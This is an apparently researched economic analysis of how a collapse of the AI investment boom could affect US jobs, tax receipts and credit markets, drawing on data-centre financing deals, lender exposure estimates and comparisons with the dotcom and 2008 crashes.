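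Jensen Huang said in February 2026 that the $100 billion plan was "never a commitment" (Fortune, 2026). Later that month, Nvidia and OpenAI replaced it with a plan for Nvidia to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026). In July, Nvidia was reportedly planning to guarantee $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a data centre. The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026) called this Nvidia's third attempt in under a year to finance its biggest customer. By mid-August, the planned guarantee was under $120 billion, according to Dina's *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (2026).

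The share purchase is too small to explain Nvidia's sales. Even if all $30 billion came back as chip orders within a year, it would be about 6% of a year's revenue at last quarter's rate. A guarantee of $120 billion would be about 25% of that revenue. Nvidia would pay nothing on it as long as OpenAI paid its rent, but OpenAI would be most likely to miss payments in a slump, when Nvidia's sales were falling too.

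Chipmakers also often guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller companies buy with borrowed money. If a chipmaker promises that a batch will be worth at least $40 million in three years and it sells for $15 million, the chipmaker owes $25 million. The Federal Reserve warned in its November report on financial stability that such arrangements may leave companies far more exposed to a downturn than the debts in their accounts suggest, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese report on the Fed's findings.

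Circular financing makes demand for chips look more independent of share prices than it is. If Nvidia's shares and profits fell, it would have less money to invest in its customers, and they would order fewer of its chips. Such deals are not always a bad sign, though. Carmakers have long lent money to people who buy their cars, and OpenAI has real customers who pay it about $50 billion a year.

### Who would lose work

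Technology companies pay many employees partly in shares, so a collapse would cut their pay before anyone lost a job. An engineer with a $200,000 salary who also receives 1,000 shares a year earns $400,000 when the shares are worth $200 each, but $300,000 when they are worth $100. The company can make up the difference with more shares, if its shareholders accept that, or with cash, if it has enough. Otherwise some of its staff will leave, and it probably won't replace them all.

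Relatively few people work in the industry, though. Technology companies have hired little during the boom, so few of their jobs depend on the boom, according to a Capital Economics analysis reported by EconoTimes. The table compares rough employment figures, based mostly on company reports and official industry counts from 2025, with total US payrolls of about 159 million.

| Group | US jobs | Share of all US jobs |
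|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Probably under 20,000 | About 0.01% |
| Hyperscalers, without Amazon's warehouse and delivery staff | About 500,000 | 0.3% |
| Makers of chips and other electronic components | About 380,000 | 0.2% |
| Caterpillar, GE Vernova and Eaton | About 100,000 | 0.06% |
| Data-centre construction | Up to 570,000 | Up to 0.4% |

Together, these groups hold about 1% of US jobs, and most of those jobs do not depend on AI. Many hyperscaler employees sell advertising or maintain office software, and many chip workers make parts for cars and phones.

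Caterpillar makes diesel generators, GE Vernova makes gas turbines and Eaton makes electrical equipment. All three recently reported a surge in business from data centres, according to 财联社. They also sell to mines, builders and power companies, so in a collapse they would lose their fastest-growing market but keep most of their customers. Because they make much of their equipment in the United States, cancelling an order with them would eliminate more American jobs than cancelling an order of the same value for imported servers.

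Construction workers are the most exposed. The US construction industry employs about 8.3 million people and does roughly $2.2 trillion of work a year, which is about 3,800 jobs per $1 billion of work. At that ratio, if companies spend $150 billion a year on building data centres, a little under a fifth of Furman's $840 billion, they support about 570,000 jobs. The true number is probably lower, because much of the cost of a data centre is for electrical and cooling equipment rather than labour. Some electricians and pipefitters would find other building work, but that would be hard near a site that had employed thousands of them.

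In the larger case, halving construction would eliminate up to 285,000 of these jobs. If the other groups cut a tenth of their staff, another 100,000 people would lose work. The total of about 385,000 is 0.24% of US jobs.

Lower household spending would do more harm. In the larger case, households' shares lose 27% of their value. By Chodorow-Reich and colleagues' estimate, the resulting drop in spending would reduce hours worked by about 0.95% within two years. If employers made the whole reduction by cutting jobs, about 1.5 million people would lose work, four times as many as in the AI industry and its suppliers.

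Together, these losses would raise unemployment by about 1.1 percentage points, from 4.0% to just over 5%, compared with two points or more in most recessions. The estimate assumes that banks keep lending and that the Federal Reserve doesn't cut interest rates in response.

### The November jobs figures

Employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November 2026. Forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Employment had grown by an average of 67,000 jobs a month over the previous year, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs.

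Unemployment nevertheless fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, largely because 178,000 people left the labour force, and people not looking for work do not count as unemployed. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called the figures "shocking", while Lindsay Rosner of Goldman Sachs Asset Management said the job market was still solid (Inquisitr's *US economy loses 6,000 jobs in November as unemployment falls to 4%* (2026)).

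One month's job figures can't show whether falling AI shares reduced hiring. The monthly estimate comes from a survey of employers and can easily be wrong by 100,000 jobs in either direction. The survey covers the pay period that includes the 12th, so most of that period came before the worst day of the sell-off, 20 November. CBS News cites high interest rates and inflation as reasons for employers to hire less.

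Employment changed little or not at all in every major industry, according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026). If the sell-off had caused the job losses, they should have been largest in technology, construction and businesses that sell to shareholders. The figures do show that employers were already hiring very little, so people who lost their jobs in a collapse would find it harder to get new ones.

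### Whether a recession would speed up automation

Some workers might never get their old jobs back. In NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026), Greg Rosalsky suggests that an AI bust could cause a recession in which employers replace workers with AI faster than they otherwise would.

The main evidence comes from the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, who studied jobs that earlier technology could easily automate, such as assembly-line and clerical work. They found that 88% of the decline in these jobs' share of US employment between 1990 and 2017 took place during recessions or in the months just before or after them.

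A plausible reason for this timing is that a busy company loses sales when it reorganises its work. In a slump it has fewer sales to lose, and it may be laying people off anyway. When business recovers, it can buy software instead of rehiring them. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found a similar change in job advertisements. Employers in the cities that the 2008 recession hit hardest raised their skill requirements the most, and kept them high for years afterwards.

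But the 88% figure only shows when the jobs disappeared, so it can't tell us how many would have survived without a recession. Companies may have made cuts a year or two earlier than planned. The period also included only three recessions, and factories, which employed many of these workers, cut jobs in recessions long before they had computers.

An AI bust could also affect automation differently from earlier recessions, because it would change the price and supply of AI. If developers competed for scarce customers, or neoclouds rented out unwanted chips cheaply, other businesses could automate at low cost. But AI developers now cover some of their costs with investors' money, and if that ran out, they might raise prices or close. NPR adds that businesses might have less to spend on AI in a downturn, and that AI may prove better at helping workers than at replacing them.

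Job losses after a collapse could last longer than expected from the fall in output alone, because companies may replace workers with AI. This would add little to the initial loss of output, since those companies would still produce something.

### Tax receipts

Governments would lose revenue mainly because people would pay less tax on capital gains, the profits they make by selling shares and other assets. Receipts can fall faster than share prices because the tax applies only to the profit, not the full sale price. If someone buys a share for $60 and sells it for $100, the taxable gain is $40. If the price falls 30% to $70 before the sale, the gain is only $10, which is 75% less. People who bought their shares long ago may still owe tax if they sell after a crash, because they paid so little for them.

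Federal revenue from capital gains tax fell 61%, from about $127 billion in 2000 to about $49 billion in 2002, according to Treasury figures. Revenue from all personal income tax fell from about $1 trillion in the 2000 budget year to $794 billion in 2003, according to the Congressional Budget Office. The recession and the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 contributed to the fall in total income tax revenue.

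Capital gains usually supply roughly a tenth of federal personal income tax, and a tenth would now be about $270 billion a year. If those receipts fell by 61%, as they did after 2000, the government would lose about $165 billion, or 0.5% of GDP. A loss of about $90 billion is more likely, because the S&P 500 lost almost half its value after 2000, compared with 27% in the larger case. The federal government can borrow to replace the money, so it would not have to cut spending immediately.

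Lower pay in shares would reduce the federal government's income tax receipts, but higher corporate tax receipts would offset part of the loss. Employees owe income tax on the value of shares when they receive full ownership of them, and their employers can deduct the same amount from taxable profit. If the value of these shares fell by $75 billion, employees taxed at 35% would pay about $26 billion less, while their employers, taxed at 21%, would pay up to $16 billion more.

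Corporate tax receipts could rise for a while if companies bought fewer chips. A law passed in 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they start using it, so a profitable company that buys $10 billion of chips pays $2.1 billion less tax that year. Nvidia pays at most $1.4 billion more on its profit from the sale. Without the sale, the government initially collects at least $0.7 billion more. It would lose money later, because the buyer would have no chips to earn taxable income from and would still have its deductions for other spending.

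California's tax receipts are more exposed than the federal government's. Many of the people who own AI shares or receive them as pay live there, and the state taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages, up to 13.3%. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises lawmakers on the budget, estimated that shares paid to employees of four technology companies accounted for almost a tenth of the state income tax that employers withheld in 2024.

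After the dotcom crash, California's personal income tax revenue fell by about a quarter, from $44.6 billion in the 2000–01 budget year to about $33 billion in 2001–02. The state now collects roughly $140 billion a year from this tax, so the same percentage fall would cost it about $36 billion. Unlike the federal government, California has to pass a balanced budget, so it would have to use its reserves, raise taxes or spend less on schools, health care and other services. If it made up the whole $36 billion by cutting spending, US GDP would fall by about 0.1%, with most of the harm in California.

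## Whether losses could spread through debt

In a collapse, lenders would lose much less than shareholders, but each dollar lenders lost could do more harm, because lenders who lose money often lend less to other borrowers. The most detailed estimate of credit losses is $60 billion to $140 billion, or at most 0.4% of GDP. Losses of that size would not cause a crisis like the one in 2008 unless banks have lent far more to the AI industry, directly or through other lenders, than US regulators' figures suggest.

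### How a loss on debt spreads

If someone buys a share for $100 and it falls to $60, they have lost $40 but don't owe anyone a payment as a result. A borrower, however, owes fixed sums on fixed dates. Interest.co.nz points out that a data centre's owner could earn too little to pay its debts even if AI is widely used and the data centre is busy.

Suppose an investment fund buys $100 million of data-centre bonds, using $50 million from its investors and $50 million borrowed from a bank. If the bonds fall in value to $60 million, the investors have $10 million left and the bank has lost nothing. If they fall to $40 million, the investors have nothing left and the bank loses $10 million.

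The loan can force the fund to sell bonds well before the bank loses anything. It may require the fund to keep its debt below 60% of the value of its bonds. When the bonds fall to $70 million, the debt is 71% of their value, so the fund has to sell some of them to repay part of the loan, even if it has never missed a payment. Those sales push down the bonds' price, and other funds that hold them may then have to sell too.

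A bank that loses money may also have to lend less. Regulators require it to have a minimum amount of capital for a given quantity of loans. Capital is the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans and $10 of capital, and wants to keep that ratio. If it loses $1 on those loans, it has $99 of loans left but only $9 of capital, which supports $90 of loans. It therefore has to cut its loans by $9. The borrowers it turns away may be restaurants or house buyers with no connection to AI.

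The general rule is:

largest cut in lending = loss × (leverage − 1)

Leverage is a lender's assets divided by its capital. To keep its leverage constant after losing $1, a lender with leverage of 2 must cut its loans by $1, one with leverage of 10 by $9, and one with leverage of 30 by $29. In practice the cut is usually smaller, because lenders can raise new capital or draw on reserves. These loan cuts help explain the finding, described by Asia Times (2025), that crashes are more dangerous when bank loans financed the investments than when people bought shares with their own money.

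### How companies pay for data centres

A large campus for training AI models costs about $8.2 billion, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). About a third of that pays for the building and its power supply, and the rest for computing equipment. Hyperscalers buy much of the equipment with their own money. Outside investors pay for a growing share of the buildings and typically borrow 70% to 80% of the cost.

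Hyperscalers are borrowing more too. *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (Furman, 2026) reports that the five biggest AI spenders used about half of the cash their businesses generated in 2024 for capital expenditure, and 95% over the past four quarters. New borrowing funded about 9% of their capital expenditure in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026. If a company pays cash for a data centre and the project fails, its shareholders bear the whole loss.

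Bonds are the simplest way for a hyperscaler to borrow. The company promises to repay from all its income, so Alphabet's bondholders would still be repaid if its data centres became worthless, as long as its advertising business stayed healthy. The hyperscalers issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, a Chicago Booth article by Stefan Hepp, who teaches there. They issued more than $120 billion in the first half of 2026.

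A hyperscaler can also rent a data centre from a developer, who borrows to build it and repays the lenders out of the rent. The credit-rating agency Moody's found that hyperscalers had promised to pay about $970 billion in rent, of which $660 billion did not appear as debt in their accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, so they have mostly rented computing power from hyperscalers, which lenders trust to pay. If a tenant leaves, the developer's owners lose money first and its lenders next. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that in a slump hyperscalers might move their work into data centres they own and give up those they rent, so landlords' business could shrink more than demand for AI does.

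Many developers borrow from private credit funds, investment funds that make loans and disclose little about them. Others turn their loans into securities. A developer or bank puts a loan into a separate company, which sells bonds that the data centre's rent will repay. There are usually senior bonds, whose holders get paid first, and junior bonds, which pay more interest but take losses first. An ordinary mortgage security spreads its risk over thousands of houses, but data-centre securities often depend on one building with a single tenant, according to *Data Centers*, Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Van Nieuwerburgh.

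Lenders who plan to sell a loan have less reason to check that the borrower can repay it, which was a serious problem with US mortgages before 2008. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early research by Pedro Gete and Amparo Mercader that finds the same practice emerging in data-centre mortgages.

Hepp's estimates of what the industry owes through each channel appear below. The order of losses is the usual one for each type of loan, but guarantees can change it.

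| Type of debt | Amount owed | Who loses first | Who loses next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own bonds | $520 billion | The company's shareholders | Bond funds, insurers and pension funds |
| Loans for particular data centres | $250 billion | The project's owners | Junior lenders, then banks |
| Private credit | About $200 billion | The borrower's owners | Investors in the credit funds, such as pension plans |
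| Securitised loans | $60 billion | The project's owners | Holders of junior bonds, then of senior bonds |
| Loans secured on chips and other equipment | $35 billion | The neocloud's shareholders | Lenders, if the chips sell for less than the debt |

The total is about $1.07 trillion. The figure for private credit is the least certain, because Hepp had to estimate it from incomplete data. The figures exclude $675 billion of rent that hyperscalers have agreed to pay on leases that have not yet begun.

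### Meta's Louisiana data centre

Meta's Hyperion project in north-eastern Louisiana shows how a company can use a huge data centre without reporting the debt that paid for it. The project cost about $30 billion, and Meta at first owned all of it. The financing then worked as follows:

1. Meta sold 80% of the project for about $2.5 billion to funds run by Blue Owl, a private credit firm, and kept 20%.
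2. The new joint venture, called Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025 by selling bonds at an interest rate of 6.58%. Debt therefore covered about 90% of the cost.
3. Meta agreed to rent the data centre on five successive four-year leases, starting in 2029 and ending in 2049. Beignet will use the rent to repay the bonds.
4. Whenever a lease ends, Meta can give up part or all of the site. Beignet must then sell that part, and if the price is below an agreed minimum, Meta has to pay the difference.

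Suppose the agreed minimum for the whole site is $20 billion, but after a collapse nobody will pay more than $8 billion for it. If Meta left, it would have to pay the $12 billion difference, and most of the loss would fall on its shareholders. Bondholders would lose money only if Meta could not pay, which is why the rating agency S&P rated the bonds just one notch below Meta's own.

Beignet is expected to have only $1.12 of cash for each $1 it owes in debt payments, according to *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026). If its income fell by more than about 11%, it could not make those payments in full without help.

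Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Beignet pays at least one percentage point more in interest than Meta would have paid on its own bonds, which adds more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. Meta pays this through higher rent. In return, it keeps the debt out of its accounts. US accounting rules let Meta leave out both the later leases and the guarantee, because it might not renew the leases and might not have to pay the guarantee, even though it will certainly do one or the other. Investors value Meta like a software company, and Van Nieuwerburgh argues that keeping that valuation is worth far more to Meta than the extra interest.

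The terms also delay any loss from Meta leaving, because it cannot leave before the first lease ends in 2033. If AI shares collapsed in 2027, Meta would still owe four years of rent on a building that had not yet opened. The bonds could still fall in price before 2033 if investors doubted Meta's ability to pay.

Meta has used a similar arrangement for a data centre in El Paso, Texas. A company called Sopaipilla raised about $12.5 billion in bonds for it, and funds run by BlackRock own 80%. When S&P lowered its outlook for Meta's credit rating to negative, it did the same for Beignet and Sopaipilla. An investor who bought both companies' bonds to spread the risk would still depend on Meta as the tenant for both.

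### Loans secured on chips

Chips are much worse security for a loan than buildings. A used AI chip is generally worth about half its original price after three years, according to the journalist Sebastian Mallaby in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast recorded in August 2026.

Suppose a neocloud borrows $80 million to buy $100 million of chips and repays the loan evenly over five years. After three years it owes $32 million and the chips are worth $50 million, enough to cover the debt. If a collapse then halved the price of used chips, they would be worth $25 million and the lender could lose $7 million. If the collapse came after only one year, the neocloud would still owe $64 million, the chips would be worth about $42 million after the same price drop, and the lender could lose $22 million. Most chip loans are recent, so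 many would still be at this early stage if a collapse came soon.

Lenders rely mainly on the neocloud's contracts with its customers. CoreWeave usually signs up a customer before it buys the chips, so if demand for AI fell, the customer would still have to pay. This works well when the customer is Microsoft, which provided about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. But according to Schmedders, at least one of CoreWeave's loans lasts about two years longer than the average contract behind it. To repay the last part of that loan, CoreWeave will have to find new customers for old chips. In a deal worth $6.3 billion, Nvidia has promised that until 2032 it will buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell.

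In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a separate company to raise $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, which lets Anthropic use the chips without borrowing money itself. If Anthropic stopped paying, the new company would sell the chips, and Broadcom, which makes them, would cover any shortfall on the senior debt. Repayment of the junior debt would depend on the resale price.

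Broadcom's promise is least reliable in the situation where lenders would need it. If Anthropic could not pay its rent, other developers would probably be in trouble too, many used chips would be up for sale at once, and Broadcom would be losing sales. Chicago Booth compares Broadcom to the companies that insured mortgage securities before 2008, which could not pay when many of the securities failed together.

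### How much lenders could lose

In a stress test, Hepp assumed that AI shares would lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion in value and traced the effect on each type of debt. A fund that has borrowed against shares may have to repay quickly when they fall, whereas a data centre with a financially sound tenant can keep paying its lenders. Large companies with good credit would mostly just pay more to borrow. He concluded that lenders would permanently lose $60 billion to $140 billion, or about 6% to 13% of the debt he counted. He calls the scenario an illustration and gives no probability that the fall will happen.

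Most of these losses would fall on private credit funds and on funds that specialise in AI infrastructure. The money in them belongs largely to pension plans and endowments, and to insurers owned by private equity firms. Banks would lose less because they usually hold senior debt. The effect on total lending depends heavily on who bears the losses. If funds with leverage of 2 bore the whole $140 billion, they would cut their lending by at most another $140 billion. If banks with leverage of 10 bore it, they could cut lending by as much as $1.26 trillion, or roughly a tenth of all US bank loans.

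The largest US banks have fairly little direct exposure. The Chicago Fed's *Tail Risk for Banks Posed by Investments in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in late 2025 their business loans to "AI-adjacent" industries averaged 9% of tier 1 capital, the core capital that absorbs a bank's losses. The figure was about 25% when it included money the banks had promised but not yet lent. These promises matter because companies in trouble often borrow as much as they can before they default.

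A bank would lose the full 25% of its core capital only if every borrower took all the money promised and repaid none of it. If borrowers defaulted on a fifth of the promised total and banks recovered 40 cents on the dollar, banks would lose 3% of their core capital. That would hurt bank profits but would not threaten most banks.

The Chicago Fed's figures are too high in that they cover all software, power and chip companies, many of which have little to do with AI. But they also leave out money that banks lend to private credit funds, which may lend it on to AI companies, because regulatory data do not show where that money ends up.

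Based on the percentages, the large banks have core capital totaling roughly $1.7 trillion to $1.8 trillion. Even if they bore all of Hepp's $140 billion, they would lose about 8% of that capital.

Private credit funds also had limited exposure to AI companies at the start of 2026. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, found that these funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies. That was nearly 8% of all private credit, but only about 5% of the average fund's loans. If the average fund lost 30% of its AI loans, it would lose about 1.5% of its total lending. If half the fund's money was borrowed, its investors would lose about 3% of what they had put in.

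Aldasoro and colleagues judged that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate", but they were less comfortable with the interest rates on AI loans. Funds charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate and other borrowers 6.1 points, so lenders seemed to think that AI loans were no riskier than average. Shareholders were paying prices that only extraordinary profits would justify. Either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were overestimating the profits, and in a collapse both could be true.

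Private credit funds have also lent more than $500 billion to software companies, by Hepp's count, and some of those companies could lose customers to AI. If AI shares collapsed because the technology disappointed, software companies would face less competition from it, and the funds' software loans might become safer as their data-centre loans became riskier. This offset would be weaker in a recession, when companies buy less software. *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), another BIS bulletin, found that the threat from AI had not yet affected software loans at business development companies, a type of private credit fund that publishes its accounts.

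### Why waiting could make the losses larger

The amount at risk is growing fast. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) reports that long-term debt and off-balance-sheet arrangements are funding a rising share of AI investment. Aldasoro and colleagues expect private credit to AI companies to reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that the extra computing power hyperscalers need would cost about $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, with debt covering about $1.15 trillion (40%).

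By a rough calculation, the same collapse in share prices could cost lenders several times as much in the early 2030s as it would now. Van Nieuwerburgh's latest estimate is that US spending on AI infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. If companies borrowed 40% of that and had repaid none of it, they would owe about $4.1 trillion. At the top of Hepp's range, lenders would lose 13% of this, or about $540 billion. A loss of 30% would come to $1.2 trillion, or nearly 4% of today's GDP.

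Borrowers may struggle to repay even without a collapse. The research firm Gartner, which Schmedders cites, projects that AI revenue up to 2030 will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data-centre owners need to cover their costs and earn a reasonable return. Fortune (2025) quotes the investor Howard Marks, who warned that overbuilding could leave some data centres uneconomic and some of their owners bankrupt.

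### How this differs from 2008

Lenders lost far more in the 2008 crisis. In April 2009, the International Monetary Fund estimated that banks and investors worldwide would lose $2.7 trillion on US loans and securities, about half of it on home mortgages. That was 19% of annual US GDP, and the same share today would be about $6 trillion. If lenders lost all of the $1.07 trillion that Hepp counts, the loss would be about 3% of GDP.

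However, a small total does not rule out a crisis. Investors held about $2 trillion of securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit) in 2007, according to Markus' Academy, and losses on these helped bring down much larger institutions. The damage grew because investment banks held mortgage securities with leverage of 30 or more and paid for them with overnight loans. When lenders refused to renew the loans, the banks had to sell at once, which lowered prices and made other lenders refuse too.

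AI lenders mostly borrow less, and for longer, than banks did before the 2008 crisis. The private credit funds that Furman examines have about one dollar of debt for each dollar from their investors, so their leverage (assets divided by investors' money) is about 2. Torsten Slok of Apollo says in the CFR podcast that banks' leverage has fallen from more than 30 at firms such as Lehman Brothers to around 10. He adds that US law caps the debt of business development companies at twice their investors' money. Insurers that hold data-centre debt rarely have to sell quickly, because they owe most of their money to people with annuities (contracts that pay a regular income), which can last 20 or 30 years.

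Slok's firm, Apollo, has a stake in the argument because its financing arm owns the company that leases chips to Anthropic. But Furman reaches the same conclusion from separate figures. He adds that households are in better financial shape than in 2008, with debt now at 66% of GDP, down from 98%.

Furman also finds it reassuring that everybody is worried. Before 2008, investors treated mortgage securities with top credit ratings as safe and built other loans on top of them. Today they charge the weaker AI companies very high interest, which helps to cover losses from defaults. This argument is less convincing for the stronger borrowers. Private credit funds were charging AI companies ordinary rates as recently as January, and many investors bought Meta's Louisiana bonds because they looked almost as safe as Meta itself. Nervous lenders are also quicker to refuse new loans, which protects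 them but can bankrupt a borrower that needs a new loan to repay an old one.

Losses would probably emerge slowly, because private loans rarely change hands and the funds that own them decide every few months what they are worth. Hepp expects a long series of failed refinancings, delayed projects and lower valuations instead of a sudden panic. The slow pace would give other lenders time to adjust but also let weak funds hide their losses for longer.

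### Signs of stress in late 2026

Investors already think some AI companies may default. CoreWeave sold bonds with an interest rate of 9.6%, but by late November their price had fallen so far that a new buyer would earn about 15% a year. A five-year bond with those terms would cost about 82 cents per dollar of principal.

The price of insurance against default also suggests a significant risk. According to Furman, insuring CoreWeave's debt costs about 12% a year, or $12 million for every $100 million insured. If lenders could expect to recover 40% of their money after a default, an insurer charging that price would break even if the chance of default were 20% a year. Insuring Oracle's debt costs about 3% a year, roughly four times as much as a year earlier, which implies a chance of about 5% by the same method. Insurers also charge for taking the risk, so the true chances are probably lower.

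Oracle matters more because it is much larger. In its 2026 financial year it spent $23.7 billion more than its businesses brought in. It also depends heavily on OpenAI, which has contracted to buy about $60 billion of computing power a year from it starting in 2027. That is more than OpenAI's revenue, which was running at about $40 billion a year in August and roughly $50 billion by early December. In July, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, the lowest grade that most cautious investors consider safe enough.

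Many bond funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt, and CFR reports that Oracle is becoming the largest non-financial borrower in the main index of such debt. If Oracle's credit rating fell by one more notch, these funds would have to sell its bonds, whether or not they expected it to default. Oracle would then pay more to borrow, and it needs to borrow to build the data centres it has promised to OpenAI.

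Some large investors have already reduced their exposure. The bond manager Pimco put about $18 billion into debt for a data centre for Meta in 2025 and $10 billion into debt for one for Oracle in April 2026. By late October it had sold about half of each holding, before prices fell.

Banks showed little sign of trouble in the Chicago Fed's most recent analysis. In the third quarter of 2025, software loans at least 90 days overdue came to less than 0.5% of core capital at every large bank. But those figures are more than a year old and predate the sell-off. The weakest part of the banks' portfolio was also in software, where about a quarter of their commitments, or $50 billion, were to companies with low credit ratings. Many of these companies make no profit and regularly need new money from investors, which would be scarce in a collapse.

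### Links that are hard to see

Banks can have large exposures to AI debt without lending to any AI company. Suppose a private credit fund lends $100 million to a neocloud and borrows half of that from a bank. An insurer invests in the fund, and the same bank lends to the insurer. Each loan may look safe on its own, but all three depend on the neocloud's customers. Economists at the BIS say that banks also provide funding lines to the separate companies that own data centres. They warn that trouble could reach the banks when those companies need to refinance or when lenders call on a guarantee.

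Schmedders argues that such links could do damage even if no large company defaulted. If a hyperscaler cut its spending plans, investors might mark down its shares, its bonds, its landlords' bonds and the neoclouds that serve it at the same time. Lenders with losses on several investments that had seemed unrelated would then hesitate to finance anything new. Shares in companies that own data centres already seem to offer less protection than before. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, they used to move by about half as much as the stock market but now move by about as much.

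Central banks take the indirect links seriously. The European Central Bank's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that euro-area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but could suffer through their strong ties to other financial companies. *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June the BIS listed AI investment, circular financing and poor disclosure of borrowers' collateral among the risks to the financial system. The article's headline compares the possible damage with 2008, a much gloomier view than Hepp's estimate or the January BIS bulletin.

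In *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*, Josh Bivens considers whether risky financing will lead to an AI-driven financial crisis and answers "I don't think so – at least not yet", because companies were paying for most of their investment out of profits. That reason is weaker now that borrowing covers about a third of the largest companies' capital spending. His conclusion still looks right at present, but mainly because AI lenders have low leverage and long-term funding. In slides for a New York Fed (2026) symposium in April, Hanson reaches a similar judgement on private credit as a whole, describing a truly systemic crisis as remote and ordinary credit stress as increasingly likely. Hanson adds that losses could appear in unexpected places, such as insurers and pension funds.

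The most important missing fact is how much banks have lent to the funds and separate companies that hold AI debt. In *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*, a Chinese report on a podcast with Van Nieuwerburgh, 许 says such arrangements have produced about $1.4 trillion of debt, of which banks hold $700 billion to $800 billion. That would equal 40% or more of the large US banks' core capital, although some of the lenders are probably foreign. The Chicago Fed counted only $150 billion of direct business loans. If 许's figure is right and much of the debt is junior, a collapse could force banks to cut lending across the economy, but banks would lose little if most of the debt is senior and the tenants are financially sound.

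It is also unclear whether the companies that have guaranteed AI debts could pay if many guarantees came due together. If Nvidia's sales halved, for example, its planned guarantee for OpenAI's data centre could cost it most of a year's operating profit. Hepp could not measure such guarantees reliably, so he cannot say how much they would reduce lenders' losses.

The damage would also depend on when loans fall due. Private credit loans to AI companies last 4.7 years on average, so many of those made in 2025 will need replacing around 2030. A collapse shortly before then would hit borrowers just as they needed new loans, while one in 2027 would give many of them time to recover.

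## What earlier crashes did to the economy

Share prices have fallen a long way several times without causing a recession. The crashes of 1987 and 2022 did little visible harm to the US economy. After the dotcom crash of 2000–2002, GDP barely fell, but employment took four years to recover. The 2007–2009 crisis did far more damage because households and banks had borrowed so much against houses.

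The table compares these crashes with the end of Britain's railway boom in the 1840s. Falls in share prices are for the S&P 500, from its highest closing level to its lowest, unless the table names another index. Changes in business investment are between whole years and adjusted for inflation.

| Crash | Fall in share prices | Fall in business investment | GDP | Unemployment | Time for employment to recover | Role of debt |
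|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1845–1850 | About two-thirds (railway shares) | About two-thirds or more (railways) | No precise figure | No national figure | Unknown | Investors still owed most of the price of their shares |
| US, 1987 | 34% | None | Grew 4.2% in 1988 | Fell | No loss | Small |
| US, 2000–2002 | 49% (Nasdaq 78%) | About 9% | Fell 0.3% | Rose 2.5 points | 4 years | Telecoms companies owed a lot, mostly to bondholders |
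| US, 2007–2009 | 57% | About 15% | Fell 4% | Rose 5.6 points | Over 6 years | Very large, in mortgages and banks |
| US, 2022 | 25% (Nasdaq 36%) | None | Grew about 2.5% | Fell | No loss | Small |

### The dotcom crash

The dotcom boom is the closest match to the AI boom, because investors in both paid high prices for companies that were building a new technology. Many internet startups had no profits, so they sold shares to pay for computers and software. Telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone yet needed. Telecoms capital expenditure reached $120 billion in 2000, about 1.2% of GDP, according to Asia Times. Data-centre investment is now about twice that share of GDP.

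Share prices fell first, then business investment, then jobs.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Share prices peak | March 2000 |
| Business investment peaks | Around the end of 2000 |
| Employment peaks and the recession begins | February to March 2001 |
| The recession ends | November 2001 |
| Share prices reach their lowest point | October 2002 |
| Business investment reaches its lowest point | Early 2003 |
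| Employment reaches its lowest point | August 2003 |
| Employment regains its peak | February 2005 |

The economy showed no damage two months after share prices peaked, and even a year later the damage was hard to see. In April 2001 the Bureau of Economic Analysis reported that GDP had grown at an annual rate of 2% in the first quarter, but it now estimates that GDP fell at a rate of 1.3%. The boom also looks smaller now than it did at the time. *Nonresidential Fixed Investment in the DotCom Boom/Bust* (Chinn, 2026) shows that business investment in early 2000 grew at an annual rate of 19.1% according to data published in 2001, but 14.4% according to the latest data. Early figures for the winter of 2026–27 could be just as misleading.

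According to a 2025 column in Truthdig, investment in computers and other information-processing equipment rose by 118% between 1996 and 2000, then fell by more than half in two years. The size of that fall is doubtful, because this equipment made up about a fifth of business investment. Halving it would account for the whole 9% drop in the table, yet companies also cut spending on offices and factories.

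### Why the recession was shallow

GDP fell by only about 0.3% in the 2001 recession because households kept spending. Consumer spending grew by about 2.5% that year, and home building rose slightly, although it usually falls in a recession.

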